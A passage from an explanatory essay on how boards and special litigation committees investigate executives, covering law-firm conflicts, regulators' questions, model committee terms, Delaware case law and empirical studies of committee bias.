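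Slights's independence does not establish that the firm is independent. Separate teams keep confidential information from passing between clients, but the firm still collects fees from both clients and wants to keep them. The separation also meant that the team advising the committee received no updates on the new financings, so the lawyers best placed to notice that the firm's work for Andreessen Horowitz was continuing to grow were not following it.

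The firm had been more cautious in the past. During Twitter's 2022 lawsuit against Elon Musk, it brought in a different firm to serve a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, on Andreessen. The firm had represented him personally in the 2000s and handled the 1995 stock-market listing of Netscape, the browser company he co-founded. Deciding whether to accuse him of insider trading would seem to call for outside lawyers even more than serving a subpoena did.

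The lawyers, like Rajaram, had ties to the investor Andreessen Horowitz. An investigation can sometimes survive one compromised participant because the others push back, but here one of the two members and the firm advising both of them had reasons to stay on good terms with the investor.

McCormick did not rule on the challenge, since Rajaram's ties had already decided the motion. She said only that advising Andreessen Horowitz on several deals while advising the committee on its trades was "suboptimal". The case therefore doesn't settle whether separate teams are adequate. The simplest solution is for the firm to decline new work from anyone connected to the subject until the committee has reported. If it won't, the committee can choose one of the other firms it interviewed.

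### What regulators ask about the lawyers

American regulators care who runs a company's investigation because they often rely on the findings. The Seaboard report (SEC, 2001), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the country's securities laws, explains why the SEC took no action against a company after a subsidiary's controller, Gisela de Leon-Meredith, falsified the books. The company's internal auditors looked into it within a week, the board hired an outside law firm, and the company dismissed her four days later. The company also gave the SEC notes and transcripts of its interviews. The report lists thirteen sets of questions the SEC would ask in future cases when deciding how much credit a company deserved.

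In the tenth set, the SEC asks whether management, the board or a committee of only outside directors oversaw the investigation. If outsiders did the work, it asks whether they had worked for the company before and, if they were lawyers, whether management had previously hired them. It also asks whether anyone limited the investigation's scope.

These questions would help to expose a chief executive who gives the job to his favourite law firm. They would be less useful in a case like Coinbase's, because Andreessen was an outside director and Wilson Sonsini's disputed work was for his investment firm. Nobody answering the questions as written would have to mention that work. The SEC also stressed that the list was neither a rule nor a promise, and that some conduct is too harmful for any cooperation to excuse. But its enforcement director still referred companies to the Seaboard report in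 a 2024 speech (SEC, 2024).

The Justice Department, which brings federal criminal cases, asks broader questions. The 2020 version of its compliance guidance, as quoted by JD Supra, told prosecutors to ask how a company ensures that investigations are "independent, objective, appropriately conducted, and properly documented", how it decides who should investigate, and who makes that decision. A company that let its chief executive choose who investigates him would have a poor answer to the last question.

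The rewards for a credible investigation have become clearer. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced its first policy on corporate crime to cover the whole department, based on disclosure, cooperation and repairing the damage. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that it replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and local prosecutors. Companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully will not have to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks the company's conduct after a settlement.

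Without a monitor, fewer outsiders can later discover what the company's own investigators missed, so choosing those investigators well matters more. But prosecutors mainly want facts they can use, and a company can satisfy them by handing over evidence against middle managers while its investigators treat the chief executive gently. Credit from a prosecutor is therefore weak evidence that an investigation of the person at the top was independent.

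### Terms to put in writing

The board can use these terms in the resolution that appoints the committee:

1. Directors with no stake in the matter, or an outside recruiter, choose three members. The subject has no vote on the names and no veto. If a member leaves, the other two choose her replacement.
2. The committee has all the board's powers over the matter. These explicitly include filing, settling and ending lawsuits, suspending or dismissing the subject, and publishing the findings. The board cannot reverse its decisions.
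3. The committee sets its own scope, and can extend it to other people, companies and periods.
4. The company pays the committee's bills promptly. The finance department sees only the totals, since an itemised invoice can reveal which witnesses the committee is interviewing.
5. Officers hand over any document the committee requests, including privileged ones. An officer who objects must take the objection to the committee and cannot simply withhold the document.
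6. Members receive a fixed fee that does not depend on their conclusions, and take no other paid work from the company or the subject for two years afterwards.
7. The board will not dissolve the committee, remove a member or reduce its powers before it reports. The company publishes this promise immediately.

The committee can put these in the lawyers' engagement letter:

1. The committee is the client. The lawyers take no instructions from management or from the company's own legal department.
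2. The firm lists its work over the past five years for the company, the subject and everyone who gained from the conduct, including their funds and businesses, and states the fees. At an AI company, the list covers major investors and cloud suppliers.
3. The firm accepts no new work from anyone on that list until a year after the committee reports. If it can't stop existing work, the committee hires a second firm for the part of the inquiry that the work affects.
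4. The firm updates the list every month and gives it to the lead lawyer and the committee, even if separate teams handle the other clients.
5. The lead lawyer's pay does not depend on income from any listed client.
6. The firm charges by the hour or a fixed price, with no bonus for a particular result and no promise of later work from the company.
7. Financial and technical advisers accept the same terms.

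## Running the inquiry and reporting what it found

Independent members with full powers can still run a poor investigation, so courts applying Zapata also examine their good faith and their work. Good faith here means working without bias and without deciding the answer in advance. Stating a conclusion before the inquiry has reached one can discredit an investigation even if the conclusion is right.

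### What investigators have to cover

McCormick (2021) applied a rule from *London v. Tyrrell* in *Diep v. Sather*, the trial ruling in the El Pollo Loco case. Under that rule, a committee must investigate every theory in the shareholder's complaint, along with the facts and sources that bear on the complaint's central allegations. Before deciding not to explore a lesser allegation, the committee must consider whether exploring it could reveal something about the serious ones.

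The El Pollo Loco dispute concerned the sale of 5.4 million shares by Trimaran's investment vehicle on May 19, 2015, for $118 million, or $21.85 each. A week before the sale, Ryan Hawley, who analysed menu prices for the company, told directors that a recent menu price rise had reduced total sales. Two days later, on a call with investors, managers gave other explanations for the weak figures. By mid-August, after the company had announced its next results, the share price was $14.56.

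The committee reviewed more than 249,000 documents and 14 transcripts of testimony from a related federal lawsuit. It interviewed 12 people, including Hawley and every potential defendant, and met formally 16 times. Its 377-page report had 408 exhibits. The committee concluded that Hawley's figures were not important enough to count as inside information, and that Trimaran had an innocent reason for the timing of its sale, because company policy had barred insiders from selling until that day.

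The committee also addressed facts that hurt its case. Trimaran's vehicle had not obtained the advance clearance that company policy required. The committee thought this did little harm, since the officer who gave clearances had known about the sale and not objected. Defendants in the federal lawsuit had agreed to settle for $20 million. In a footnote that did not give the sum, the committee concluded that they settled to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. These answers are thin, but McCormick accepted them as reasonable.

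Leaving damaging facts out of the report can cast doubt on the investigators' good faith. Will (2023), in *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation*, describes an earlier case, *Sutherland v. Sutherland*, in which a one-member committee's report omitted suspicious payments to a defendant. They were the largest identified payments to any individual defendant, and the kind of conduct that had led the shareholder to sue. The report did include similar information that helped the defendants. The shareholder learned of the payments only after winning a dispute over documents, and the judge in that case doubted the committee's good faith.

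The Baker Hughes committee, whose only member was Gregory Ebel, investigated more than the complaint alleged. Shareholders claimed that General Electric (GE), which controlled Baker Hughes and badly needed cash, had pushed the company into unfair deals in 2018. Ebel and his advisers spent nine months and more than 6,300 hours on the inquiry, reviewed over 110,000 documents and interviewed 22 witnesses. They also looked into whether GE had tried to undermine the directors who oversaw the negotiations, which the shareholders had not alleged, and their report included a section on weaknesses in the process. The judge, Lori Will, ended the suit.

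The amount of work a committee does does not decide these cases. Financier Worldwide describes a 2024 ruling on the used-car retailer Carvana, in which a committee succeeded with 16 interviews and a 170-page report. Oracle's committee had lost despite interviewing more than four times as many people.

| Committee | Witnesses interviewed | Length of report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2003 | 70 | 1,110 pages | Lost, because of both members' ties to Stanford |
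| El Pollo Loco, 2021 | 12 | 377 pages | Won |
| Baker Hughes, 2023 | 22 | 320 pages | Won |
| Carvana, 2024 | 16 | 170 pages | Won |
| Coinbase, 2026 | 21 | 332 pages | Lost, because of one member's ties to an investor |

In a derivative suit, the complaint sets the minimum scope. McCormick declined to fault the El Pollo Loco committee for ignoring legal claims that Kevin Diep had not made. An internal investigation often has no complaint, so the board can define the accusation narrowly and then find it unproven. To prevent this, the investigators should write out each allegation, ask the people who made it to confirm the wording, and answer every one in the report. Ebel's lawyers did something similar by first meeting the shareholders' lawyers to hear their theories.

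### Who does the work, and what they collect

Committee members can show in several ways that they supervised their lawyers. Ebel attended 20 of the 22 interviews. Carvana's members helped choose whose files to search and whom to question. In 2026 a California court, applying Delaware law, heard six days of evidence about a committee's investigation at the online retailer ART.com. According to Financier Worldwide, the court rejected as "nitpicking" the complaint that the committee had not attended interviews.

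A board investigating its chief executive should do more than this minimum. Much of the case may depend on whether he is telling the truth, and a board member who reads only a lawyer's memo can't see how he reacted to difficult questions.

The committee's own lawyers should also decide which files to search. Baker Hughes's law firm, Davis Polk, had worked on the disputed deals. The committee's lawyers dealt with Davis Polk only on administrative matters such as obtaining documents and arranging interviews, and Ebel testified that the firm played no part in the substance of the inquiry.

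Will was lenient about gaps in the evidence. The committee asked some witnesses for text messages but did not insist, partly because some said they did not use texts for business. For 30 years, one defendant, James Mulva, had deleted his emails soon after receiving them, and he continued after receiving a legal notice to preserve them. The committee relied on other people's files instead. Will thought both choices were reasonable given how much other evidence the committee had.

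A board should not copy the decision on texts. The committee did hand over Ebel's own messages, which included some of the most awkward evidence in the case. Staff at an AI company may discuss a safety test mainly in chat, so investigators who accept only email could miss the events they are supposed to examine.

### Deciding too early

The clearest example of prejudgment comes from HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran hospitals and clinics. In May 2002 its chairman and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, sold shares for over $74 million. In July he sold another $25 million worth to the company to repay a loan. In late August HealthSouth announced that a change in federal Medicare payments for therapy would cut its annual earnings by $175 million. The share price fell by nearly half within two days. Shareholders alleged that Scrushy had known the change was coming.

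Strine, in *Biondi v. Scrushy*, set out what the board did next:

- **September 17.** The board appointed a special litigation committee of two, Larry Striplin and Jon Hanson. Both sat with Scrushy on the board of a football charity, and a college stadium in Alabama was called Scrushy-Striplin Field. The resolution gave the committee the board's powers but also seemed to let the company keep seeking dismissal of a related suit, whatever the committee thought. On the same day HealthSouth hired the law firm Fulbright & Jaworski to investigate the same share sales for the whole board.
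- **September 23.** William Owens, the new chief executive and himself a defendant, announced that Scrushy had "absolutely no knowledge" of the Medicare change until August.
- **October.** Robert May joined the board and became the committee's chairman. Striplin resigned after press reports about a large contract that HealthSouth had given his glass company, and publicly praised Scrushy's leadership.
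- **October 30.** HealthSouth announced that an outside investigation had cleared Scrushy. Its press release quoted May, who said the law firm's review "puts to rest any question" about what Scrushy had known.

A week before that press release, the committee's lawyers had written to the shareholders to ask what the committee should investigate. Biondi's lawyer sent a detailed reply in November and, according to the shareholders, never heard back.

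Judges normally pause a derivative suit while a committee works, but they are less willing to if the company asks late. In a 2025 case over Abbott Laboratories' infant formula, for example, the court postponed testimony but let the exchange of documents continue. In January 2003 Strine refused to pause the HealthSouth suits at all, because he could not imagine ever accepting this committee's advice to end them. May's statement alone was enough for him to refuse, since shareholders would always suspect that the committee had written its final report "to paper a decision that had already been made", however good the report was. He would have left Hanson's tie to Scrushy for later, and the muddled resolution, which the board had since corrected, would not have decided the matter either.

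The committee's lawyers replied that the press release had merely attributed the words to May. That might have been a good defence if May had denied saying them, but he never did. A company's statement of confidence, such as Nvidia's, can do similar damage if made before investigators finish.

Prejudgment is harder to recognise when it happens inside a boardroom. In 2016 El Pollo Loco joined its accused directors and officers in asking the court to dismiss Diep's suit. Two future committee members, William Floyd and Carol Lynton, were on the board at the time. The minutes of one meeting recorded an update on "pending litigation" but did not mention the motion. One of the two was sure the board would have discussed the motion but could not remember the details.

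The Delaware Supreme Court voted 4-1 to accept them. Sidley's *Don't Let the Fox in the Henhouse* quotes the majority's view that "mere familiarity with an issue does not compromise independence". Justice Valihura dissented, reasoning that somebody had authorized the company to file the motion and that companies act through their boards. The motion also attacked the claims that Floyd and Lynton later had to investigate.

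Her argument is stronger than the majority's, because a gap in the record should count against a committee under Zapata review, and here it helped the committee. Proskauer's *Divided Delaware Supreme Court Decision Highlights Issues About Director Independence* raises the possibility that vague minutes and poor memories saved the committee, though it advises boards not to write vague minutes on purpose.

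Other facts did favour the committee. Neither member had been on the board when the disputed sale took place, and both disclosed their ties from the start, whereas Oracle's committee had left the other side to discover its ties. Lynton had eaten with the family of Trimaran's founder, Dean Kehler, about 20 times in 35 years, mostly when their children were young. McCormick had found Lynton's independence harder to decide than Floyd's. According to Reed Smith, the Supreme Court majority also thought the relationship closer than one would ordinarily expect, but gave weight to her openness about it and to her established business career.

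A company can avoid the problem by taking no position on an accusation that its own directors may later have to investigate, or by choosing committee members who joined the board after it took one. El Pollo Loco's third committee member, Douglas Babb, had joined later, and nobody challenged him. Will also counted joining later in Ebel's favour, but by the dates in her ruling, Ebel joined Baker Hughes's board on May 10, 2019, before the defendants filed their motions to dismiss on June 7. Nothing in the ruling suggests that he helped to decide on those motions.

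### Contact with the subject

While Ebel was investigating Lorenzo Simonelli, Baker Hughes's chief executive and chairman, the two exchanged messages that touched on the special litigation committee (SLC). Ebel asked to talk to him about "an SLC matter". In April 2020 he told Simonelli that an interview with a company manager in Italy had a "good outcome". In June he mentioned that he was about to interview another defendant, and added, "Thanks for the wine btw!"

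Each message had an innocent explanation. Ebel testified that he had wanted to know when new directors might arrive because he was considering adding one to the committee. The "good outcome" meant finishing the interview at all during Italy's pandemic lockdown. Simonelli had sent wine to every director for an online social event. Written records supported much of this. Minutes showed that the committee had discussed adding a member, and the lawyers' memo of the Italian interview recorded a poor internet connection.

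Will believed Ebel after hearing him testify in person, but said that some of the messages should not have been sent. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her ruling in February 2024. Quinn Emanuel, which represented Ebel's committee, reports in *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Propriety of Live Testimony at Zapata Hearing* (2024) that the justices also approved her use of live testimony.

Even a harmless message can reveal to a subject whom the committee has interviewed, and that person may work for him. A sitting director can hardly go nine months without talking to the chief executive, but she can refuse to discuss the inquiry with him. Her lawyers can handle practical questions, such as when new directors will join, through someone who is not under investigation. She should also keep a dated list of her other contacts with him, because she may have to explain them years later, as Ebel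 did when testifying about texts more than two years old.

### Why the report should be in writing

Outsiders can test a written report against other evidence. In the Baker Hughes case, the shareholders' lawyers compared the report with 12,190 pages of documents and questioned Ebel and two of his financial advisers under oath. They noticed that the committee had praised the "independent" advisers to the directors overseeing the deals but had not mentioned that some advisers on the deals, including J.P. Morgan, Davis Polk and Lazard, had also worked for GE.

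Will called the omission unfortunate but not fatal, because the interview memos showed that the committee had asked about these conflicts. Nobody would have noticed the omission if the committee hadn't written a report, and the committee would have struggled to show that it had looked into the conflicts if it hadn't kept the memos. Written records also helped Carvana's committee members when they could not remember details of the investigation months later.

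Shareholders may test a committee's independence, good faith and methods, but they may not reopen the whole dispute. Will refused to order the release of most of the additional documents the shareholders wanted, but she did order the release of files about how Ebel had come to join the board.

When investigators only brief the board orally, as they did in OpenAI's review of Sam Altman, outsiders cannot make even these limited checks. Directors may also remember the briefing differently, and those who join later have to rely on their colleagues' accounts. Writing a report also makes investigators decide whether the evidence supports each finding.

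### The case for oral findings

**Privilege.** Opponents in court usually cannot demand a company's privileged material or its lawyers' preparations for litigation. A company that shares either with outsiders can lose this protection. People suing the company could then use the investigation's report as a guide to its weaknesses, and shareholders would ultimately bear the cost.

This is a good reason to protect legal advice, but it does not justify having no report. Investigators can put the facts and their conclusions in one document, which the company can publish, and their advice on its legal risks in another, which it can keep private. Reporting orally instead of in writing does not reliably protect the information either. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Florida held that a law firm had given up protection for its interview notes by describing them orally to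 the Securities and Exchange Commission.

**Candour.** Employees may refuse to criticise a chief executive if he could later read what they said. Delaware's Supreme Court took this concern seriously in a 2025 ruling on another Oracle case, according to Financier Worldwide. A committee had investigated, tried to settle and then handed the suit back to the shareholders, who received what the committee had reviewed and relied on, except privileged material such as its interview memos. The court thought complete disclosure could make people less candid with future committees.

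The committee's memos were protected because it was no longer asking a judge to end the suit, so nobody needed to test its work. A committee that wants a judge to clear the defendants has much less reason to keep its memos secret, and Ebel's committee handed over its memos and minutes. When an internal investigation clears a chief executive, the board is also asking outsiders to trust the result, so it should be similarly open. It can protect witnesses by leaving out their names and other identifying details.

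A named executive could sue for defamation if a report wrongly accuses him of misconduct. But a false spoken accusation can be defamatory too, and most of the risk comes from spreading the accusation widely. Investigators can reduce the risk by letting him respond to a draft of the findings about him, including his reply in the report, and separating what the evidence establishes from what they suspect. American law also generally protects relevant statements in court filings from defamation claims.

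A board that cannot publish everything has three reasonable options:

1. **Redact the report.** The committee, not management, decides what to remove, and gives a reason for each cut, such as protecting a witness. Readers can then see how much is missing and from which parts.
2. **Publish a summary that someone has checked.** HealthSouth's October press release shows why this matters. After HealthSouth claimed that Fulbright & Jaworski had cleared Scrushy, the company had to issue a second statement. The firm had found no interview or document establishing that he knew, but expressed no view on what anyone should infer from the facts. The investigators, or a retired judge without ties to the company, should compare the summary with the full report and sign a statement that it is fair.
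3. **Lodge the full report with an outsider.** A special litigation committee can file its report with the court, under seal if necessary. When there is no lawsuit, the board can give it to a regulator with authority over the matter. This prevents anyone from quietly rewriting it, but the regulator may never read it, and giving it the report may end the privilege.

A signed summary and a lodged report work well together because anyone who later obtains the full report can check the summary against it. This gives the signer a reason to be careful.

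### Warning signs from outside

Employees, reporters and shareholders usually see only announcements, but they can still look for these signs. Most can have an innocent explanation, but early exoneration and the lack of a written report are hard to excuse because the board controls both.

1. A director, the new chief executive or a member of the committee vouches for the subject before the investigators have reported.
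2. The company hires a second team to examine the same question, and that team answers to the full board.
3. The company keeps arguing that the accusation is false while its committee is supposed to be considering it.
4. A member leaves and the company does not explain why.
5. The announcement gives the number of documents and interviews, but not the questions that the investigators tried to answer.
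6. The finding is narrower than the accusation. "We found no document showing that he knew" does not mean that he didn't know.
7. The people who made the accusation say that nobody interviewed them.
8. The published findings contain nothing unfavourable to the company or the subject, and no unanswered questions.
9. The company announces the result in its own words, and the investigators do not put their names to it.
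10. The investigators wrote no report, or nobody outside the company has been able to read it.

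## How well the doctrine has worked

In the 1980s, most American law professors came to believe that special litigation committees almost always side with the accused. Much of the evidence came from James Cox, a law professor at Duke University. In 1982 he surveyed published court opinions and found about twenty committee decisions. In all but one, the committee concluded that the suit was not in the company's interest. By 1988 he had counted 44 decisions, and still only one committee had recommended pursuing the claims. If committees gave the same answer regardless of the facts, outsiders could learn nothing about the accused from it.

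### What committees decide

Myers, in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (2009), recounts this history and explains why published opinions were a misleading source. Judges mostly write opinions when somebody objects. When a committee settles a suit, the shareholder's lawyers and the defendants usually both want the judge to approve the settlement, so there is no dispute to write about.

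Myers searched companies' filings with the SEC from 1995 to 2004 instead. He found 106 committees, about half of them at organisations formed in Delaware, and identified what 97 of them decided between 1993 and 2006. Of these, 58 sought to end the suit against every defendant, 29 settled at least one claim and ten pursued at least one. Only 27 of the 97 decisions appeared in published opinions. Committees sought dismissal in 74% of the published decisions and 54% of the unpublished ones. They settled in 7% of the published decisions and 39% of the unpublished ones.

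Myers's method of counting makes committees look somewhat better. If a committee settled with one defendant and dropped the claims against everyone else, he recorded a settlement. In a case that a federal appeals court decided in 1982, for example, a committee agreed to settle with seven defendants and asked the court to dismiss the claims against 23 others. He also had to infer many of the settlements from the order of events in the filings, which don't usually show whether the committee started the talks.

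Myers also found that the company's median recovery was 0.75% of its value when a committee pursued claims, 0.25% when it settled and zero when it sought dismissal. He gave two explanations, which are equally plausible. Committees may pursue strong claims, settle close ones and drop weak ones. The committee's decision may instead determine the recovery whatever the merits, because a shareholder has little bargaining power once a committee opposes the suit.

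Myers could not determine how often committees act against a chief executive who still has the job, because companies did not reliably disclose who the defendants were. The executives he mentions in cases that committees pursued had already left, including a former chief executive and two former executives whom one company defeated at trial. He also cites Deborah DeMott, who wrote a treatise on derivative suits and suggests that committees may be more willing to pursue claims after a company changes hands or after startling abuses. Suing people who have already lost their power is little evidence that a committee would have the courage to accuse a sitting chief executive.

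A larger study by Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas reached a harsher conclusion, finding consistent evidence that committees favour management. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, collected 384 cases from 1990 to 2015 in which a company used a committee, or about 15 a year. The *Journal of Corporate Finance* published the work in 2020 as *How do legal standards matter?*

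| | Myers | Krishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 106 committees, 97 with a known decision | 384 cases involving a committee |
| Period | 1993 to 2006 | 1990 to 2015 |
| Committee sought to end the suit | 60% of known decisions | 43% of all cases, or 73% of those with a report |
| Committee chose to settle or pursue claims | 40% of known decisions | 12% of all cases, or 20% of those with a report |
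| Suits that ended in dismissal | 20% | 46% |
| Suits that ended in settlement | 70% | 40% |

Part of the disagreement comes from counting reports. In 40% of the cases that Krishnan and colleagues collected, the committee never filed one. A committee that settles a case often doesn't need to file a report, so a count of reports misses settlements, much like a count of published opinions. The gap in final outcomes is harder to explain. A quarter of the committees in the larger sample did not involve public companies, and the samples cover different periods, but neither fact obviously explains why one dismissal rate is more than twice the other.

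The larger study's main evidence of bias is that 40% of the suits settled, for a median of about $6 million, although committees had recommended settling or pursuing claims in only 12%. Krishnan and colleagues infer that committees oppose valuable claims. But a company may also pay to get rid of a weak suit, since defending it costs money and takes up managers' time. Myers found that 28 of 53 suits settled even after the committee had decided to seek dismissal, and the median recovery in those settlements was zero.

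### Whether stricter judges make a difference

Krishnan and colleagues also compared states and found that most courts fall at or between the New York and Delaware approaches, which Weidner (2022) calls the two contrasting paradigms. Iowa is an outlier because its Supreme Court decided in 1983 that the risk of bias was too great for courts to defer to such committees at all.

In the states with the weakest review, committees recommended dismissal more often, more suits ended in dismissal and fewer ended in large settlements. Delaware suits had the lowest rates of both recommended and actual dismissal. This is consistent with committees behaving better when they know a judge will check their work.

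The comparison assumes that similar suits arise everywhere. But Krishnan and colleagues also think that defence lawyers prefer to use committees when shareholders sue Delaware companies outside Delaware. If lawyers choose where to use a committee, the suits in lenient states may differ from those in strict ones. The researchers controlled for the type of claim and the year, but controls can't capture everything a defence lawyer knows about a case.

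It is also unclear whether the 2003 Oracle ruling, which rejected a committee of two Stanford professors, changed how committees behave. In Myers's data, the share of committees seeking dismissal fell from 71% in 2001 and 2002 to 53% from 2003 to 2006, but there were so few committees that the fall could be chance. Krishnan and colleagues, who had nine more years of cases, found that Delaware suits over disloyalty or backdated share options were more likely to settle after Oracle. But most of the backdating suits followed scandals in 2005 and 2006, so there were few earlier ones to compare them with.

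### How often courts refuse

Judges ruled on 32 of the committee requests for dismissal that Myers could trace. They granted 20 in full and two in part, and refused ten, nearly a third. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court later reversed one of the refusals. Lack of independence is the recorded reason for only two of the ten refusals, but many filings give no reason.

The 31% refusal rate covers only cases that reached a ruling, so it doesn't show what share of all committees are flawed. In 16 more cases the parties settled before the judge ruled. Shareholders' lawyers tend to settle for little when they expect to lose, and companies pay more when they expect the committee to fail, so judges mostly rule on cases whose outcome is uncertain. Committees are also rare, appearing in 2% to 4% of the derivative complaints filed in Delaware against public companies in 1999 and 2000, and nobody knows what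 committees would have decided in the rest.

Recent rulings look better for committees. Committees won four of the five decisions under Delaware law since 2022 that Financier Worldwide discusses, and Coinbase's lost. Lawyers chose those cases to illustrate points for company clients, so they are not a representative sample.

Neither study provides much evidence about safety failures. In a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case, shareholders allege that directors ignored signs of danger or never set up a system to detect them. For many years judges usually dismissed these claims early, so companies had little need for a committee. *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* (2024) reports that no court ruled on how far to defer to a committee in such a case until November 2023, eight years after the larger dataset ends.

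### Why directors might protect each other

*Bias in the Boardroom* (Cox and Munsinger, 1985) gave the theory of structural bias a psychological basis. Munsinger was a psychologist, and he and Cox drew on decades of experiments to argue that three pressures work together.

Chief executives have traditionally picked directors who will get on with the rest of the board, and people tend to feel warmly towards whoever chose them. Cox and Munsinger cite the Hawthorne studies, in which factory workers chosen for a special group became more productive and viewed their employer more favourably. Some social scientists thought pay explained the result better.

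**Group loyalty.** In experiments by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, people sorted into groups on a pretext, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred, divided money between the groups. They often accepted a smaller payment for their own group to widen its lead over the other. Directors have much more in common than the members of those groups did, and they may see a shareholder who sues as an outsider.

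People simplify hard decisions by ignoring some possible outcomes, which is called editing. In Cox and Munsinger's example, a suit has a 20% chance of bringing in $500,000, a 40% chance of bringing in $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing $400,000. Its expected value is $100,000 + $40,000 − $160,000, or a loss of $20,000. Dismissal also costs $20,000, so a cautious committee would drop the suit. Now suppose the chances of the big win and the loss are both 30%. The suit is then worth $70,000 on average, and a committee that cared only about expected value would continue it. But a director who dreads suing a colleague may think only about the $400,000 loss and drop this suit as readily as the first.

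Cox and Munsinger took the "near perfect record" of defendants before committees as a sign that directors were editing in this way. Myers later showed that published opinions had exaggerated this record, so there was less to explain. The experiments also involved factory workers, schoolboys and strangers, not directors who had lawyers to advise them and a judge to satisfy. Myers concluded that any structural bias operates only "at the margins". That goes too far, because he could not tell how strong the claims were. A committee that drops half of all good claims and one that drops only bad claims could produce the same 60%.

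Page (2009), in *Unconscious Bias and the Limits of Director Independence*, bases the argument on more than twenty years of social psychology rather than on the committees' record. He argues that directors often have preferences they are unaware of, and that good faith does not stop these from affecting their decisions. If he is right, a director's sincere belief in her own independence is weak evidence of it, and McCormick treated Rajaram's testimony that way in the Coinbase case. Page considers closer review by judges, a larger role for other decision makers and changes to how directors decide. A board can make the last change itself, for example by having someone argue the accuser's case to the committee.

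### Rewards that come later

Delaware judges have mostly asked what a director already owes the subject or could lose by opposing him. In *Beyond Beholden*, Lin (2019) examined what a director might gain afterwards. She studied freezeouts, deals in which a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else, at Delaware companies between 2000 and 2014. She checked whether the supposedly independent directors who had negotiated with the controlling shareholder later worked for his other companies.

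Thirty-six percent of the controlling shareholders had given at least one such director a post at another of their companies. The rate was 54.8% for those who controlled several public companies and 4.5% for the others. Individuals did it more often than families or corporations with many owners, probably because a person who controls a company alone can give someone a board seat without anyone else's agreement.

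One of her examples is the investor Ronald Perelman's purchase of the rest of M&F Worldwide. Less than a year after the deal closed, two of the four directors who had negotiated with him joined the boards of other companies he controlled. Strine, the trial judge, still found one of them, Viet Dinh, independent. Strine wanted evidence that someone had offered or at least discussed the new post before the committee approved the deal. But a director who has watched earlier committee members get seats can expect one without an offer.

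Lin's figures show that the rewards exist, but not that they change decisions. Her sample contains only completed deals, so it can't show whether directors who blocked a deal were rewarded less. She also studied negotiators rather than investigators. Her two measures are still useful to anyone choosing an investigator. The temptation of future rewards is greatest when the person under investigation controls several companies and can fill their boards without anyone's approval. The Coinbase ruling suggests that judges have begun to take future benefits more seriously, since McCormick cited an email in which Rajaram asked Andreessen Horowitz to keep him in mind for its investments.

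In *Independence Reconceived*, Hill and Nili (2024) argue that directors who qualify as independent under current standards often do not act as independence requires. They cite the lack of any visible effect on companies' financial results and the steady flow of corporate scandals. The scandals are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody can count the ones that independent directors prevented. Still, the objection is a good reason not to assume that directors labelled independent will act independently, since the label usually means only that they lack certain ties.

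### Reputation, liability and pride

Defenders of committees reply that directors have strong reasons to be honest. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that directors want seats on other boards, so they try to build a reputation for tough supervision. Veasey made a similar argument in the Martha Stewart case. If this argument is right, directors should suffer when they fail and benefit when they stand up to management.

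The research Lin summarises has mixed results. Directors who opted their companies out of a state law protecting managers from takeovers later received more board seats. Directors who ignored shareholders' proposals were more likely to lose seats elsewhere. Several of Enron's directors had to leave other boards after the energy company collapsed in 2001. But directors of companies that had backdated share options did about as well as anyone else in finding new seats. Directors of companies with poor share returns were more likely to lose their seat, but also more likely to gain another, often at a better company.

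Levit and Malenko (2014) offer an explanation based on a mathematical model. In the model, companies with strong governance look for directors who protect shareholders, while companies controlled by their managers look for directors who will leave management alone. Directors build whichever reputation most companies want, which makes strong governance stronger and weak governance weaker. The reputation argument may therefore hold in an industry where boards regularly remove chief executives, and fail in one where founders choose their own directors.

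Fear of liability puts less pressure on committee members. Outside directors of public companies almost never pay damages out of their own pockets, because insurance or the company covers them. A committee member who goes easy on a colleague is more likely to be embarrassed in a court opinion than to lose money.

Professional pride is harder to measure, but it probably matters. The Oracle committee's members accepted less than their usual rates and produced more than a thousand pages. Pride can explain why people with obvious ties work hard and write careful reports, but it doesn't remove the ties, and a proud investigator may be especially slow to notice them.

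### Where the test breaks down

Some directors pass the independence test although an outsider could reasonably doubt them. In the Carvana case, shareholders objected that committee members were defendants in unrelated insider-trading suits, had approved the disputed share offering, or had been on the board when the company first asked the court to dismiss the claims. According to Financier Worldwide, the judge rejected these objections. A director whom shareholders are suing elsewhere may well sympathise with a colleague in the same position, and the court in *Zapata* worried about this kind of empathy.

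The second step was supposed to catch cases like this, but judges seldom rely on it. In the El Pollo Loco, Baker Hughes and Carvana cases, the committee passed the first step and the judge ended the suit. In the Oracle and Coinbase cases, the committee failed the first step and the judge stopped there. In the WeWork case, Bouchard used the second step only as an extra reason to refuse to end the suit. The second step did not change the result in any of these six cases. Financier Worldwide says a judge at this stage may apply the "highly deferential business judgment rule", although under *Zapata* judges should use their own judgment. Krishnan and colleagues describe Delaware courts as willing to use that judgment, and the possibility may make committees more careful. But a shareholder who can't defeat a committee on independence or methods has little reason to expect help from the second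 step.

Another weakness is that a board can't know in advance whether a court will find that a candidate's friendships compromise their independence. Delaware's judges have openly accepted this. Lin quotes Veasey, who was chief justice at the time, saying that "we can't set down rules for independence", though he thought judges could recognise it. In the Oracle opinion, Strine defended the uncertainty as a consequence of fitting each decision to its facts. That trade-off is reasonable for a court, which sees one case at a time with full evidence, but bad for a company, which may spend a year on an investigation before it learns that it chose the wrong person.

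Coinbase's case shows how long a ruling can take. Grabski sued in April 2023, two years after the disputed sales. The board did not appoint its committee until February 2024, and the committee asked the court to end the suit about a year later. The two sides then argued for months about documents and testimony. Grabski submitted three expert opinions so late that McCormick struck them out. She ruled on January 30, 2026, almost five years after the sales.

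In Myers's data, suits with a committee ended an average of 28 months after filing, faster than the four years an earlier study had found for shareholder suits in general. Coinbase's suit had lasted longer than 28 months and was no closer to a decision on whether anyone had done wrong. During such a delay, an accused chief executive can stay in charge while witnesses leave and memories fade.

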